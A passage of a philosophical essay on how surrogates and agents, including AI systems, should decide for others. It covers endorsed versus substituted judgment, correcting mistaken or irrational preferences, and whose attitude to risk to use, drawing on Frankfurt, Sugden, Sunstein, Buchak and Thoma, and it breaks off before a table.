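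In Watson's view, people usually start by considering what is worth doing, not by inspecting their desires, and their wishes about their own desires follow from the answer. A person's values are the principles and ends that he would set out, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. Nobody can step back from all their values at once, because they need some values to criticise the others. Ben can question his loyalty to his sister by appealing to fairness or to his own needs.

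This is enough for an agent. Ben's friend needs to know only whether paying the fees fits with the other things Ben thinks worthwhile and whether Ben has any serious objection to it. The friend doesn't have to find a final level of approval. Watson's view also explains why regret alone doesn't prove that someone disowns a preference. He describes people who grew up believing that divorce is wrong and still shrink from it, although they no longer see any reason to stay married. Their guilt is left over from their upbringing. Similarly, the woman who avoids needles might feel ashamed because her brothers used to laugh at her, even though she thinks her fear does no harm. Her surrogate should then ask what she thought of the shame.

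### When people deceive themselves

People are often wrong about what they value, and sometimes they prefer to be wrong. Frankfurt says there is as much room for self-deception about second-order desires as about ordinary ones. Ben may say what he does about his sister out of love, or because he has gambling debts and wants to feel better about himself. If he has talked about her fees for three years and never paid any, his friend has some reason for doubt.

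A promising way to test what people say they value is to look at whether they made sacrifices for it or tried to change. Frankfurt's unwilling addict tries everything he can think of to overcome his craving. If Ben once asked a casino to ban him, or regularly sent his sister money on the morning his wages arrived, his statements become much more believable. So does the woman's regret about needles if she saw a therapist about them twice before giving up. Relying on conduct and ignoring what people say is less promising, because endorsed judgment exists for people whose conduct doesn't match their values, and we would have to dismiss the angry man's apologies along with Ben's excuses.

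Idealised endorsement gives agents another way to set aside a person's stated values, because reflection can include learning the truth about oneself. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Betty, who is passionate about a cause but might see it differently if she knew what was producing her feelings. An agent who was sure of that would have a reason to discount her enthusiasm. But agents can rarely be sure, and almost any value looks suspicious to someone determined to explain it away. It seems safer to take people's stated values as real unless there is specific evidence against them, such as when someone mentions a value only to people they want to impress.

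### When reflection could end in more than one place

The result of reflection may depend on the order in which a person hears things and on how they are worded. Suppose Ruth recovers enough to talk. In the morning the surgeon tells her that half of such patients get home, and in the afternoon a neighbour describes a miserable recovery from the same operation. She might think of the neighbour as one of the unlucky half. If she hears the neighbour first, she might take the surgeon's figures as an attempt to persuade her. The surgeon could also put it more gloomily and say that half of patients never get home. Ruth would have the same information in each case, but she might reach a different view of what she is willing to go through.

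The ice-cream test suggests a partial remedy. The testers vary the order of the flavours and look for a preference that stays the same. An agent can similarly imagine different routes to the principal's values and rely only on those the principal would reach by every sensible route. Idealised endorsement gives a definite answer only where V(P, R) supports the same option for every reasonable R. Where it doesn't, the agent lacks evidence, and there may also be no fact about what the person would endorse, just as there may have been none about what John Storar would have chosen.

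The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considered this problem for humanity as a whole. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a future superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want under the same conditions. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it has a diamond in it, but the diamond is in box B, his extrapolated volition is for box B. Harder questions may have no clear answer. Yudkowsky calls it "spread" when the extrapolation is unpredictable or random, and "muddle" when it contradicts itself, as when someone would want a banana only until he got one. Where humanity's future choices show a lot of spread, he thinks the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. He would also require much more confidence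 to act on a distant extrapolation that recommends something positive than to heed one that warns against a mistake.

Leaving options open is good advice when a surrogate can follow it, but if Ruth's operation is only possible now, waiting amounts to refusing it. Her son then has to rely on evidence of what she valued, including her long record of accepting hard treatment and not regretting it.

Actual endorsement is less exposed to the problem because Ruth has lived her life in one particular order, but it isn't immune. If she had met the neighbour thirty years ago, she might have come to value a peaceful death above a hard recovery. But everyone's values depend partly on such accidents, and people usually still regard those values as their own. Unlike an accident her son invents, one that really happened to Ruth helped make her who she is.

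### Whose reflection is it?

Endorsed judgment gives the agent a dangerous amount of freedom. A friend who despises gambling will easily persuade himself that Ben, deep down, despises it too. Under substituted judgment, he would at least have to admit that Ben would have played, but endorsed judgment lets him overrule that choice and claim to be faithful to the real Ben.

Surrogates are most at risk of substituting their own beliefs for the patient's when the standard is idealised endorsement. Railton's adviser is a version of the patient with full factual information, so whether the adviser of a Jehovah's Witness would still refuse blood depends on whether the religion is true. A surrogate who shares the faith will think that the adviser refuses, while an atheist will think that the adviser has given up the faith and accepts the transfusion. Both can apply the procedure sincerely and still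 reach the answer that fits their own beliefs. A surrogate can avoid this by holding the patient's faith fixed, but that returns to what the patient actually endorsed.

Yudkowsky allows a superintelligent AI to extrapolate people's wishes a long way, but he is much stricter about people doing it. He thinks a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering with each other "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. The rule needs adapting when someone can't be reached, but Ben's friend can still ask himself whether Ben, on hearing about the fees tomorrow, would say "yes, that's what I wanted", or whether it would take a long argument to persuade him.

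*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, by the philosopher Robert Noggle, describes a related intuition, that the aims we use to judge how well someone's life has gone must not be completely alien to that person's own aims. An agent can use this as a practical test. Before setting aside a choice Ben would have made, the friend should be able to point to something Ben said or did that counts as rejecting it. "He would have regretted it if he had thought about it" isn't enough, because anyone can say that about any choice they dislike.

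The contented gambler provides another check. If the friend would also find a reason to keep the contented gambler out of the tournament, then he is acting on his own opposition to gambling, not on Ben's regret. This check doesn't make the agent neutral, because someone still has to judge whether Ben's regret was serious. But with actual endorsement, other people can look at the same remarks and bank transfers and tell the friend if he is wrong.

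### When several options fit

Even clear values may not favor one option, as with Ruth's choice between Tuesday and Wednesday. Phillips and Wendler think this is probably true of most choices, and hope that knowing it will make the task less of a burden for families. Rosati notes that an ideal adviser could also find several lives tied for best.

Some ties occur because there are several good ways to serve the same value, and further facts will often break these ties. For example, a discount for early payment would make paying the year's fees in full better by Ben's own values than paying half now.

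Other ties come from values that the person never ranked. Suppose Ruth valued her independence and dreaded burdening her son. After the operation she could go home, where he would have to visit every day, or to a nursing home, where he wouldn't. If she stood behind both concerns and never said which mattered more, either choice may fit the life she endorsed. A small change, such as a nicer room in the nursing home, probably wouldn't settle it, which suggests that the options aren't exactly equal and that her values don't determine which is better.

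Her son can then consider how much daily visiting he could manage. Phillips and Wendler don't allow surrogates to put their own preferences in place of the patient's, but her values have already ruled out the worse options, and she cared about the burden her care would place on him. He should also prefer a choice that she could reverse if she recovers enough to object. A month's trial at home keeps the nursing home available, while selling her flat to pay for the nursing home would make it very hard for her to go back.

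## Preferences that are mistaken, irrational or disowned

Ben's taste for poker is faulty because he rejects it. Other preferences have faults that people don't notice or don't mind. An agent who treats all these preferences alike may copy mistakes that nobody would want copied, or overrule people who just live differently.

Some preferences rest on a false belief. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden, 2016), Bill has eaten a high-fat diet for years and thinks he is eating sensibly. Other preferences come from an error of reasoning, such as sensitivity to framing (how a choice is presented). In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017), Thomas is seriously ill and unsure about an operation. He agrees if his doctor stresses how much he could lose without it, and refuses if the doctor stresses how much he could lose by having it.

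A compulsion or addiction can lead people to do what they already think is a bad idea, as when Ben plays poker. Deprivation can also shape what people want. Suppose Mira has lived in one damp room for thirty years and says she wants nothing better, because she long ago stopped wanting what she couldn't afford. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Preferences can also contradict each other even if none looks wrong alone. Priya, for example, prefers the first of three flats to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

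An odd preference needn't be faulty. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood may understand the medical risks and fully endorse the refusal. A man who always asks for seat 17 on the train has no reason for it, but he doesn't need one, because the preference does no harm.

Suppose each of these people has left a decision to an agent and can't be consulted. The table shows what the agent should do under each standard.

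| Preference | Substituted judgment | Best-interest standard | Endorsed judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief: Bill's fatty meals | Order them (disputed) | Order healthier meals | Order healthier meals (disputed) |
| Framing: Thomas's operation | Depends on the doctor's wording (disputed) | Choose whatever is better for him | Choose whatever fits his values (disputed) |
| Compulsion: Ben's poker | Enter the tournament | Pay off the card | Pay his sister's fees |
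| Adaptation: Mira's damp room | Leave her there | Move her (disputed) | Leave her there (disputed) |
| Inconsistency: Priya's flats | Depends on which flats are available (disputed) | Choose the flat that is best for her | Depends on which preference she would give up (disputed) |
| Odd but endorsed: refusing blood | Refuse | Depends on the theory of well-being (disputed) | Refuse |
| Harmless whim: seat 17 | Book it | Book it | Book it (disputed) |

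Under substituted judgment, Bill's agent orders the fatty meals only if K, the imagined conditions in which Bill chooses, includes his false belief. If Bill were better informed, he might order something else. Endorsed judgment is harder to apply because Bill has never rejected his diet. But he presumably wants to stay alive, so the agent can order different meals as a better means to an end he already has. This wouldn't work if Bill would rather keep his diet and die younger.

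For Thomas, K has to include a doctor, and which doctor it includes determines the answer. His values may determine the answer under endorsed judgment, for instance if he cares most about seeing his children grow up and the operation gives him the best chance of that. If his values don't favour either option, both are acceptable.

Mira would probably be warmer and healthier elsewhere, which on a hedonist or objective-list theory counts in favour of moving her. A desire theorist has to decide whether a desire produced by poverty counts. Under actual endorsement she stays, provided she approves of her life there and hasn't merely given up hoping for anything else. Under idealised endorsement she might move, because a month in a dry flat could change her mind. An agent who can arrange that month should do so and let her judge.

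If only two flats are available, Priya's agent can predict her choice under substituted judgment. With all three available, her pairwise preferences don't show which flat she would pick or which preference she would abandon on reflection, so neither substituted nor endorsed judgment gives a clear answer.

Whether a transfusion is in the Jehovah's Witness's best interest depends on whether avoiding transfused blood is part of what makes his life go well. A desire theorist may think it is, while a hedonist would weigh the distress the patient would feel on waking against the years he would gain.

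The man's preference for seat 17 is like a preference for sugar in tea. He has never endorsed it, so a strict reading of endorsed judgment would ignore it. It is better to read the standard as discounting the preferences people reject and letting their other preferences stand unless these conflict with something they value.

### Irrational preferences that people stand behind

Here, a preference is irrational if it depends on bad reasoning or conflicts with the person's other preferences. Whether a preference is irrational does not determine whether the person disowns it.

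Sugden imagines a questionnaire for Jane, who is healthy but seriously overweight and usually picks cream cake over fruit in her cafeteria, although she knows what dieticians advise. She might say that she resolves not to have cake and then can't resist it. Or she might say that her grandparents were fat and lived to a great age, so she probably will too, that she plans to eat better in a few years, or that her friends eat just as badly. The last three answers contain familiar errors, such as giving too much weight to personal experience, but Jane thinks the experts' advice doesn't apply to her and isn't admitting to any failure.

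Jane may not even disown her weakness of will. In another version of the questionnaire, she says that she has resolved to eat less cake but doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions. Sugden thinks it is coherent to value spontaneity in this way. An agent ordering Jane's lunch might have good reasons to choose fruit, but could not claim that she had rejected the cake.

People can also disown a preference that isn't irrational. Suppose Nora loves thrillers but thinks she ought to prefer serious novels. She knows what both are like, her taste is steady, and she can put a thriller down whenever she wants. After surgery she is too drowsy to choose an audiobook, so her husband has to pick one. Under a strict reading of endorsed judgment, he should put on a serious novel, but a thriller seems kinder and more sensible. Nora has never acted on her regret, and he would be taking it more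 seriously than she does if he chose the novel. Mild disapproval shouldn't outweigh something a person enjoys so much. Ben's case is different because his regret is stronger and, by his own values, the money has a much better use.

### Should an agent copy a mistake?

Suppose a man would refuse an operation because he is poor at judging probabilities and overestimates its dangers. If he has capacity and says no, his doctors must accept his refusal, however bad his reasons. Phillips and Wendler explain this by the value of liberty, much of which lies in other people not running our lives. Once he is unconscious and has left no instructions, he is no longer making a decision that others could interfere with. His surrogate can still serve what he cared about, but that doesn't include his miscalculation, which he relied on only because he thought it was correct. If his surrogate repeats it, he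 loses what he was trying to protect.

Phillips and Wendler apply the same reasoning to a patient who tends to choose an option described as avoiding a harm over one described as gaining a benefit. His surrogate may know which wording would have swayed him, but that is no reason for the surrogate to let the wording decide.

This is convincing when the mistake is clear, but it is hard to say where correction should stop. A surrogate who begins by correcting a patient's arithmetic might go on to treat his dread of hospitals, his lack of interest in old age and finally his religion as errors too.

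Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a proposal by other economists that shows how easily this can happen. A physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered survey questions about risky treatments. The patient's answers don't fit expected utility theory, which values an option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

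EU = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

The physician therefore fits prospect theory to the survey answers, which allows for the ways people seem to distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses. Roughly, the theory replaces each probability p with a weight w(p) and multiplies the value of losses by a number λ. After estimating w and λ, the physician removes the supposed biases by setting w(p) = p and λ = 1, and chooses the option that then has the highest expected utility.

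Suppose an operation cures 99% of patients and kills 1%. The patient's utility is 1 for full health, 0 for death and 0.97 for living without the operation. The operation has an expected utility of 0.99, so it is the better choice under the corrected model. But if the patient answers as though a 1% chance of death were 5%, the operation is worth only 0.95 to him and he would refuse it.

The 5% could mean that the patient overestimated the operation's death rate, in which case the physician has corrected a false belief. But the patient might have known the odds exactly and still given the worst outcome more weight than expected utility theory allows, which need not be an error. His survey answers would be the same either way, so the physician has "corrected" him without knowing whether he made a mistake.

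One reasonable limit is for the agent to correct only beliefs that it can check and that the principal would have wanted to get right, and to set aside other attitudes only if the principal rejected them, as the woman did with her fear of needles. If a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood only because he thinks most transfusions transmit HIV, his surrogate can discount that belief, but not a belief that God forbids transfusions. Some cases will be borderline. A man's belief that he would be miserable in a wheelchair, for example, is partly a prediction and partly a view of what makes life worth living. The difficulty of such cases is no reason for a surrogate to act on a plain mistake about the odds.

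### The search for true preferences

Economists face the same problem when they try to measure what is good for people by looking at what they choose. Experiments cast doubt on their traditional assumption that each person has stable preferences that don't depend on context. In one that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had just been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked about selling it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some money, so it is unclear which figure shows what the mug was worth to them. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon than just after lunch.

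Many economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have preferred without them. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification", a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. It resembles idealised endorsement, except that the economist imagines someone who reasons without error instead of someone who reflects on their values.

Infante and colleagues object that this approach assumes an "inner rational agent", with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. He knows precisely how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these advantages may not settle how he should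 weigh health against enjoyment. If they don't, and he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Removing all of Joe's errors may therefore leave his choice as dependent on the display as before.

An economist could reply that a fully rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be a stretch to say this ranking had been hidden inside Joe all along. Hausman doesn't think sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

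Their objection leaves room for correcting particular mistakes. They accept, for example, that someone who pays too much for electricity because the tariffs are confusing would really prefer the cheaper supplier. Success can be measured independently in this case because the electricity is the same and only the price differs. An agent can correct Bill's belief about his heart in much the same way. But an agent can't assume that Thomas's reactions to different doctors conceal a true preference about the operation.

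### Better off, as judged by themselves

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend presenting choices in ways that steer people towards better options without removing any. They say they aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden thinks they switch between two meanings of this test, although it sounds like one that any agent could use.

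Thaler and Sunstein sometimes seem to use people's own judgment to mean the judgments they would make with full information, attention and self-control. This covers Bill, but he actually thinks his diet is fine, so experts who say they are serving his judgment are overruling it. At other times, Thaler and Sunstein seem to mean judgments that people already hold but fail to act on. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashew nuts that his dinner guests were eating too fast, and they immediately thanked him. Sugden agrees that the guests wanted this, but he thinks such cases are much less common than Thaler and Sunstein suppose.

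Sunstein replies that the test was meant to limit what paternalists may do, not to rebut the charge of paternalism, since he and Thaler accept a mild form of it. He compares their approach to a satellite navigation device, which finds a better route than the driver would but lets the driver choose the destination. He also thinks that self-control problems are common. One of his examples is Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started, can't quit, and is glad when gruesome pictures on cigarette packets make him stop. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had a self-control problem and 22% said they didn't.

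Sugden answers that the survey question is very easy to say yes to, because it covers any issue, large or small, in any part of life. It also began by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, which itself nudges people towards saying yes. He would rather look at how many people use devices to restrain themselves. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locked gamblers out of their accounts for a time, and users locked about 3,000 accounts a week. Even if no one used it twice, that would be under 6% of users in a year. This is a better test than the survey, but it probably misses people like Ben, who regret gambling but never press the button. Many of the firm's users may also gamble too rarely to need it.

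For an agent, whether this principal has a self-control problem matters more than how many people have one. A regretful smoker like Ted passes on either of Sugden's readings, and so does Ben. The dispute over Thomas is more troubling. Sunstein thinks Thomas will be content with whichever decision his doctor steers him to, so his own judgment can't settle which way to steer him, and the doctor has to consider directly what is good for him. Sugden doubts that Thomas's contentment would last. Just before surgery, Thomas might read a website that presents the same facts the other way round and wish he had refused.

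An agent should therefore be careful about relying on the principal's later approval. If Ben's friend pays the fees and Ben thanks him the next day, his thanks are good evidence, because Ben had been saying for years that he wanted this. If Thomas's wife accepts the operation and he is grateful afterwards, his gratitude may only show that she and the surgeon described it favourably, since he might have been equally grateful if she had refused.

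### People who break their own rules

Economists have also tried asking people whether their inconsistent choices are mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, on six standard rules of rational choice. One rule is transitivity, which Priya breaks. It requires anyone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. Another, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires anyone who picks A from A, B and C to still pick A over B when C is removed.

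In the first stage, participants saw each rule as a diagram with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. They could let the rule choose for them or choose for themselves, and either decision could affect their payment. On average, about 85% accepted each rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about 10% accepted these, so participants weren't just agreeing to whatever they were offered.

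Participants then chose between actual lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Participants broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they hadn't accepted 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. In 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and left the conflict in place 37% of the time. The few remaining cases were mixed. When their choices conflicted with one of the opposite rules, they changed the choices only 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time.

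The 47% are the best evidence that people can regard their own choices as mistakes, because they accepted a general rule, saw that they had broken it, and sided with the rule. The 37% are harder to interpret. Some participants may have been tired. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to review, people left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved but 65% of the last. Others may have liked the rule in general and still wanted to make an exception, so an agent can't treat a choice as disowned merely because it breaks a principle the person accepts.

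The results also differ between rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found that, when revising, people favoured the standard rule over its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They then tested the latter on 451 people online. Participants who broke the standard rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for its opposite. This supports the original finding, though the effect was smaller. 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both. Some of them probably didn't understand what they were accepting, which makes it risky to treat agreement with an abstract rule as a considered value.

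Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion with a modified design. They dropped the implausible opposite rules, which might have made the standard ones look more attractive, and let everyone review all their choices, including people who had never accepted a rule. They also used lotteries that gave people a possible reason to break a rule. In one pair, both lotteries offered a 20% chance of €30, but the first had a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first therefore had better odds overall. But the same draw decided both lotteries, and on some draws the first would pay nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who would hate to miss out like that might knowingly choose the second.

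Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as intentional if the person kept the choice and finally rejected the rule, and as a mistake if the person changed the choice and accepted the rule. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional, and the rest were mistakes. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every rule they tested except the one about choosing a lottery that is better on paper. Many people whose choices look irrational to an economist therefore stand by them even after seeing the rule they broke.

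These experiments involve small sums and unfamiliar rules, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often patients would disown a decision about surgery. But the experiments suggest a way to find out what a particular person thinks. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed people the inconsistencies in their answers to hypothetical questions and let them reconsider. A doctor could do something similar with a patient who expects to lose capacity, and record the patient's final choices, which earlier answers they reject, and why.

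This would help Priya's agent more than any general theory of rationality. Transitivity implies that she must give up at least one of her three preferences, but not which one. If she can look at all three flats together, she may realise that she preferred the third to the first only because she had forgotten about the stairs. If nobody asked her in time, her agent should judge the flats by what she values in a home, and may choose any of those that tie.

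## Whose attitude to risk the agent should use

An agent can know what a principal values and how likely every outcome is, and still not know what to choose. Thoma (2022) shows this in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* with the case of Helen, who is unconscious and has a life-threatening condition. Her brother has to choose between two treatments. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten her life by two years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise won't shorten it at all. Neither affects her quality of life, and Helen values each remaining year equally.

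Treatment 2 has the smaller expected loss, 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years, so someone who cares only about the average will choose it. But many people would rather give up two years than risk losing 18. They have a different risk attitude, meaning they give the bad outcome more weight than its probability and value alone would justify. A growing number of decision theorists think both choices are rational. If they are right, Helen's brother needs a risk attitude as well as her values and the odds to choose for her, and hers may differ from his.

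### How a risk attitude changes the choice

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory of such attitudes, risk-weighted expected utility. List the possible outcomes from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ). Start with the utility of the worst one, then add each step up to a better outcome, weighted according to the chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + Σₖ₌₂ⁿ r(pₖ) [u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁)]

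Here pₖ is the probability of getting xₖ or something better, and r is the person's risk function. This function can vary from person to person, and ordinary expected utility is the special case where r(p) = p (*Risk and Rationality*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

Treatment 2 has a worst outcome of −18 and a 0.9 chance of an 18-year improvement on that, to zero. With r(p) = p, its value is −18 + 0.9 × 18 = −1.8, which is better than the −2 of Treatment 1. With r(p) = p², the weight on the improvement falls to 0.81, and the value is −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42. Treatment 1 is still worth −2, so it is now the better choice, although Helen values the outcomes as before. Mild caution is enough to produce this result, since Treatment 1 is better whenever r(0.9) is below about 0.89.

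Defenders of ordinary expected utility theory can also describe the cautious choice, by giving the loss of 18 years more than ten times the disutility of losing two. The utility function then reflects Helen's attitude to risk. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the ordinary theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. On either theory, Helen's brother still has to decide whether to use a function that reflects her attitude to risk or one that reflects his own.

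### Three answers

Thoma distinguishes three answers. On the permissive answer, Helen's brother may use any rational attitude to risk, including his own. On the required answer, he must use one particular attitude whatever he or Helen thinks. It might be risk neutrality, for example, or the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. On the deferential answer, he must use Helen's attitude, or his best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out.

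These answers don't correspond one-to-one with the three standards. Under substituted judgment, the agent uses whatever attitude would have shaped the principal's choice, even one she dislikes in herself. Under endorsed judgment, the agent defers only to an attitude the principal endorses. The best-interest standard is compatible with all three answers. If being exposed to a risk she hates is itself bad for Helen, her brother has to consider her attitude. If only her years of life matter, he may be free to use his own attitude or may have to be neutral.

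An agent that defers to its principal's attitude to risk may find that the principal has more than one. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a client who is cautious about both short-term investments and how much money they will have at retirement. Safe investments protect the client from a bad year but make it more likely that their savings will be too small when they retire. The adviser has to decide which kind of caution to follow.

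### Arguments about deference

Buchak finds it intuitive that we must defer to a person's risk attitude when we know it. The philosopher Luc Bovens finds it perfectly reasonable to choose more conservatively for other people than they would for themselves, even if their own choices would be fully informed and ideally rational. Since these intuitions conflict, both positions need supporting arguments.

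One argument for deference is that a person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are in their interest. Buchak's *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximising gambles can be rational and beneficial* (2016) applies this idea to volunteers for studies of possible HIV cures. On this view, Treatment 1 is better for a cautious Helen and Treatment 2 for a risk-neutral one, though both value years of life in the same way. Buchak has since partly moved away from this position. Thoma cites a 2021 account by Buchak and Jacob Nebel on which, if reasonable risk attitudes disagree about two gambles, it is indeterminate which is better for someone, whatever that person's own attitude. Helen's caution would then not make Treatment 1 better for her, and deferring to it would need another justification.

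Bovens supports the permissive answer by appealing to the agent's sense of responsibility. Helen's brother may feel that he can't let her lose 18 years when he is the one deciding. If the point is only that he would feel terrible, his feelings are one more outcome to weigh, and if he weighs them he is no longer choosing purely for Helen. So Bovens must mean that the attitude to risk is properly up to the person deciding. But then it is unclear why the brother may be more cautious than Helen but not bolder. A bolder brother could say just as sincerely that he can't let her give up two years when she would probably have lost none.

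Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that the usual reasons for deferring to patients' values also apply to their risk attitudes. Deference respects patients' autonomy. It also serves their well-being, because what people prefer either makes up their well-being or is good evidence of it, and people have preferences about risks as well as outcomes. But simple deference seems wrong in two cases Makins describes. One patient always plays safe and wishes she didn't, because she misses out on benefits she wants. Another habitually takes risks and thinks himself foolhardy. Makins concludes that doctors should defer to the risk attitude a patient endorses on reflection, which is endorsed judgment applied to risk.

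Ben is like the second patient. A friend investing money for him shouldn't copy the appetite for risk that leads him to play poker. But if Ben regrets gambling because it harms his sister, he may still be happy to take risks when only he can lose, such as leaving a steady job to start a business. The friend needs to know whether Ben rejects his appetite for risk in general or only when it puts others at risk.

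Critics of Makins reply that doctors can't easily find out what patients think of their own risk attitudes, and that setting aside a patient's actual attitude is more paternalistic than he admits. The first objection is fair, since most people have probably never considered whether they approve of their own caution. The best solution is to treat a settled attitude as the person's own unless they have rejected it, as with other preferences. A doctor then needs evidence that the patient endorses the attitude only when there is some sign that they regret it.

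Lisa Hecht, another philosopher, has argued that it is objectionably paternalistic not to defer to the other person's attitude to risk. Helen's brother accepts that her attitude is as reasonable as his, so one might answer that he doesn't think her judgment is poor. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, thinks this makes the brother's position harder to defend. Someone who overrules another person usually claims to know better, but the brother would be replacing her attitude with his own without claiming that.

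### Is caution an end or a means?

Suppose Helen would have chosen Treatment 1, but her brother chooses Treatment 2 and she loses no years of life. Thoma uses a case like this to explain why the dispute is hard to settle. If Helen was cautious only because she wanted a long life, she got everything she wanted. If she also cared about not being exposed to the risk, her brother deprived her of something she valued, even though the treatment turned out well.

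Decision theorists disagree about which description is correct. On Buchak's theory, utilities capture all of a person's ends, and the risk function describes how the person pursues them. H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley instead think that people can value chances themselves, so Helen might simply want to avoid a 10% chance of losing 18 years. If they are right, the usual reasons for deferring to someone's values apply to risk attitudes too. The case for deference is weaker on Buchak's view, because an agent can serve all of Helen's ends without pursuing them her way.

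Thoma compares a purely instrumental attitude to risk to a shopper's habit of taking the left-hand one of two equally good lettuces. Someone shopping for her has no reason to copy the habit. But an attitude to risk may matter more than that, because it might be part of someone's character or a kind of resolution about how to weigh good and bad chances. Even then, the person may not want others to follow it, since a cautious woman might be glad to have a more daring agent.

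That last possibility is a reason to ask why the principal is cautious. If Helen avoids risks because she can't bear the worry of waiting for the result, her reason may not apply while she is unconscious. If she thinks it reckless to stake years of her life on a gamble, that reason still applies, and she could fairly object to the gamble even if it succeeded. Her brother may know which reason is hers without a theory of risk attitudes. For example, she may once have been relieved when he made a bold decision about their parents' house that she couldn't face.

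### When the agent doesn't know

If Helen's brother hasn't seen her for twenty years, he may have no idea how she feels about risk. Buchak's Risk Principle, which Mogensen quotes, is that the agent should assume the person has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason" unless the agent knows otherwise. Buchak suggests that it is reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more.

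This default is very cautious. For a fifty-fifty gamble, Buchak's limit means that r(0.5) is 1/6, compared with 1/4 for r(p) = p². The function r(p) = p^2.58 meets this limit. An agent using it for Helen would accept a sure loss of up to 4.3 years to avoid Treatment 2, whose expected loss is 1.8 years.

Buchak defends the default on the grounds that people could reasonably fault an agent for taking too much risk, but not for being too careful within these limits. She imagines a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver would need the passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but could fix the belts and arrive late without asking, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk.

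Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that the principle ignores the harm of losing a chance at something better. A client whose adviser is too cautious loses possible gains, which are worth as much to the client as money already in the bank. Assuming that losing the money in the bank matters more is already risk-averse, so that assumption can't justify risk aversion as the default. The carpool example also makes the harm of caution look small, because the passengers lose only a few minutes. Helen loses two years because of caution, and she has good reason to complain if she would have taken the gamble.

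Hecht adds that an agent may sometimes take more risk for people who are badly off. If the safe option guarantees someone a life below a decent minimum, a gamble may be their only chance of rising above it. Julian Jonker, by contrast, thinks people's vulnerability gives agents especially strong reasons for caution. Hecht's argument is better where playing safe preserves a terrible situation, while Jonker's worry is more pressing where people have a little and could lose it.

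Buchak has also suggested that choosing for one person under risk is like distributing benefits among that person's possible future selves, with special concern for the worst off. Thoma objects that this would seem to require caution even when the agent knows that the person is bold. Buchak (2026) proposes a single framework, based on the same link between risk and distribution, for both known and unknown attitudes to risk. Any such comparison faces the difficulty that only one of Helen's possible future selves will exist, so no actual person ends up worse off for the sake of another.

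Most agents have some evidence of the person's attitude to risk but aren't certain of it, so it matters which of Buchak's two conditions they follow. Her Risk Principle applies unless the agent *knows* that the person's attitude is different. Elsewhere, she allows an agent who has "some reason to think" that the person would take more than a minimal risk to take it for them. Ruth's son has such a reason, because his mother accepted hard treatment twice and didn't regret it either time. The second condition is more sensible, since the first would make him ignore this evidence merely because it falls short of knowledge.

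### Deferring to several people at once

Deference can have a surprising drawback when an agent decides for more than one person. Suppose a doctor must choose one plan for two unconscious patients, Ivy and Tom, who have caught the same infection. The infection is equally likely to be any of three strains. The table shows how many extra years each patient would live.

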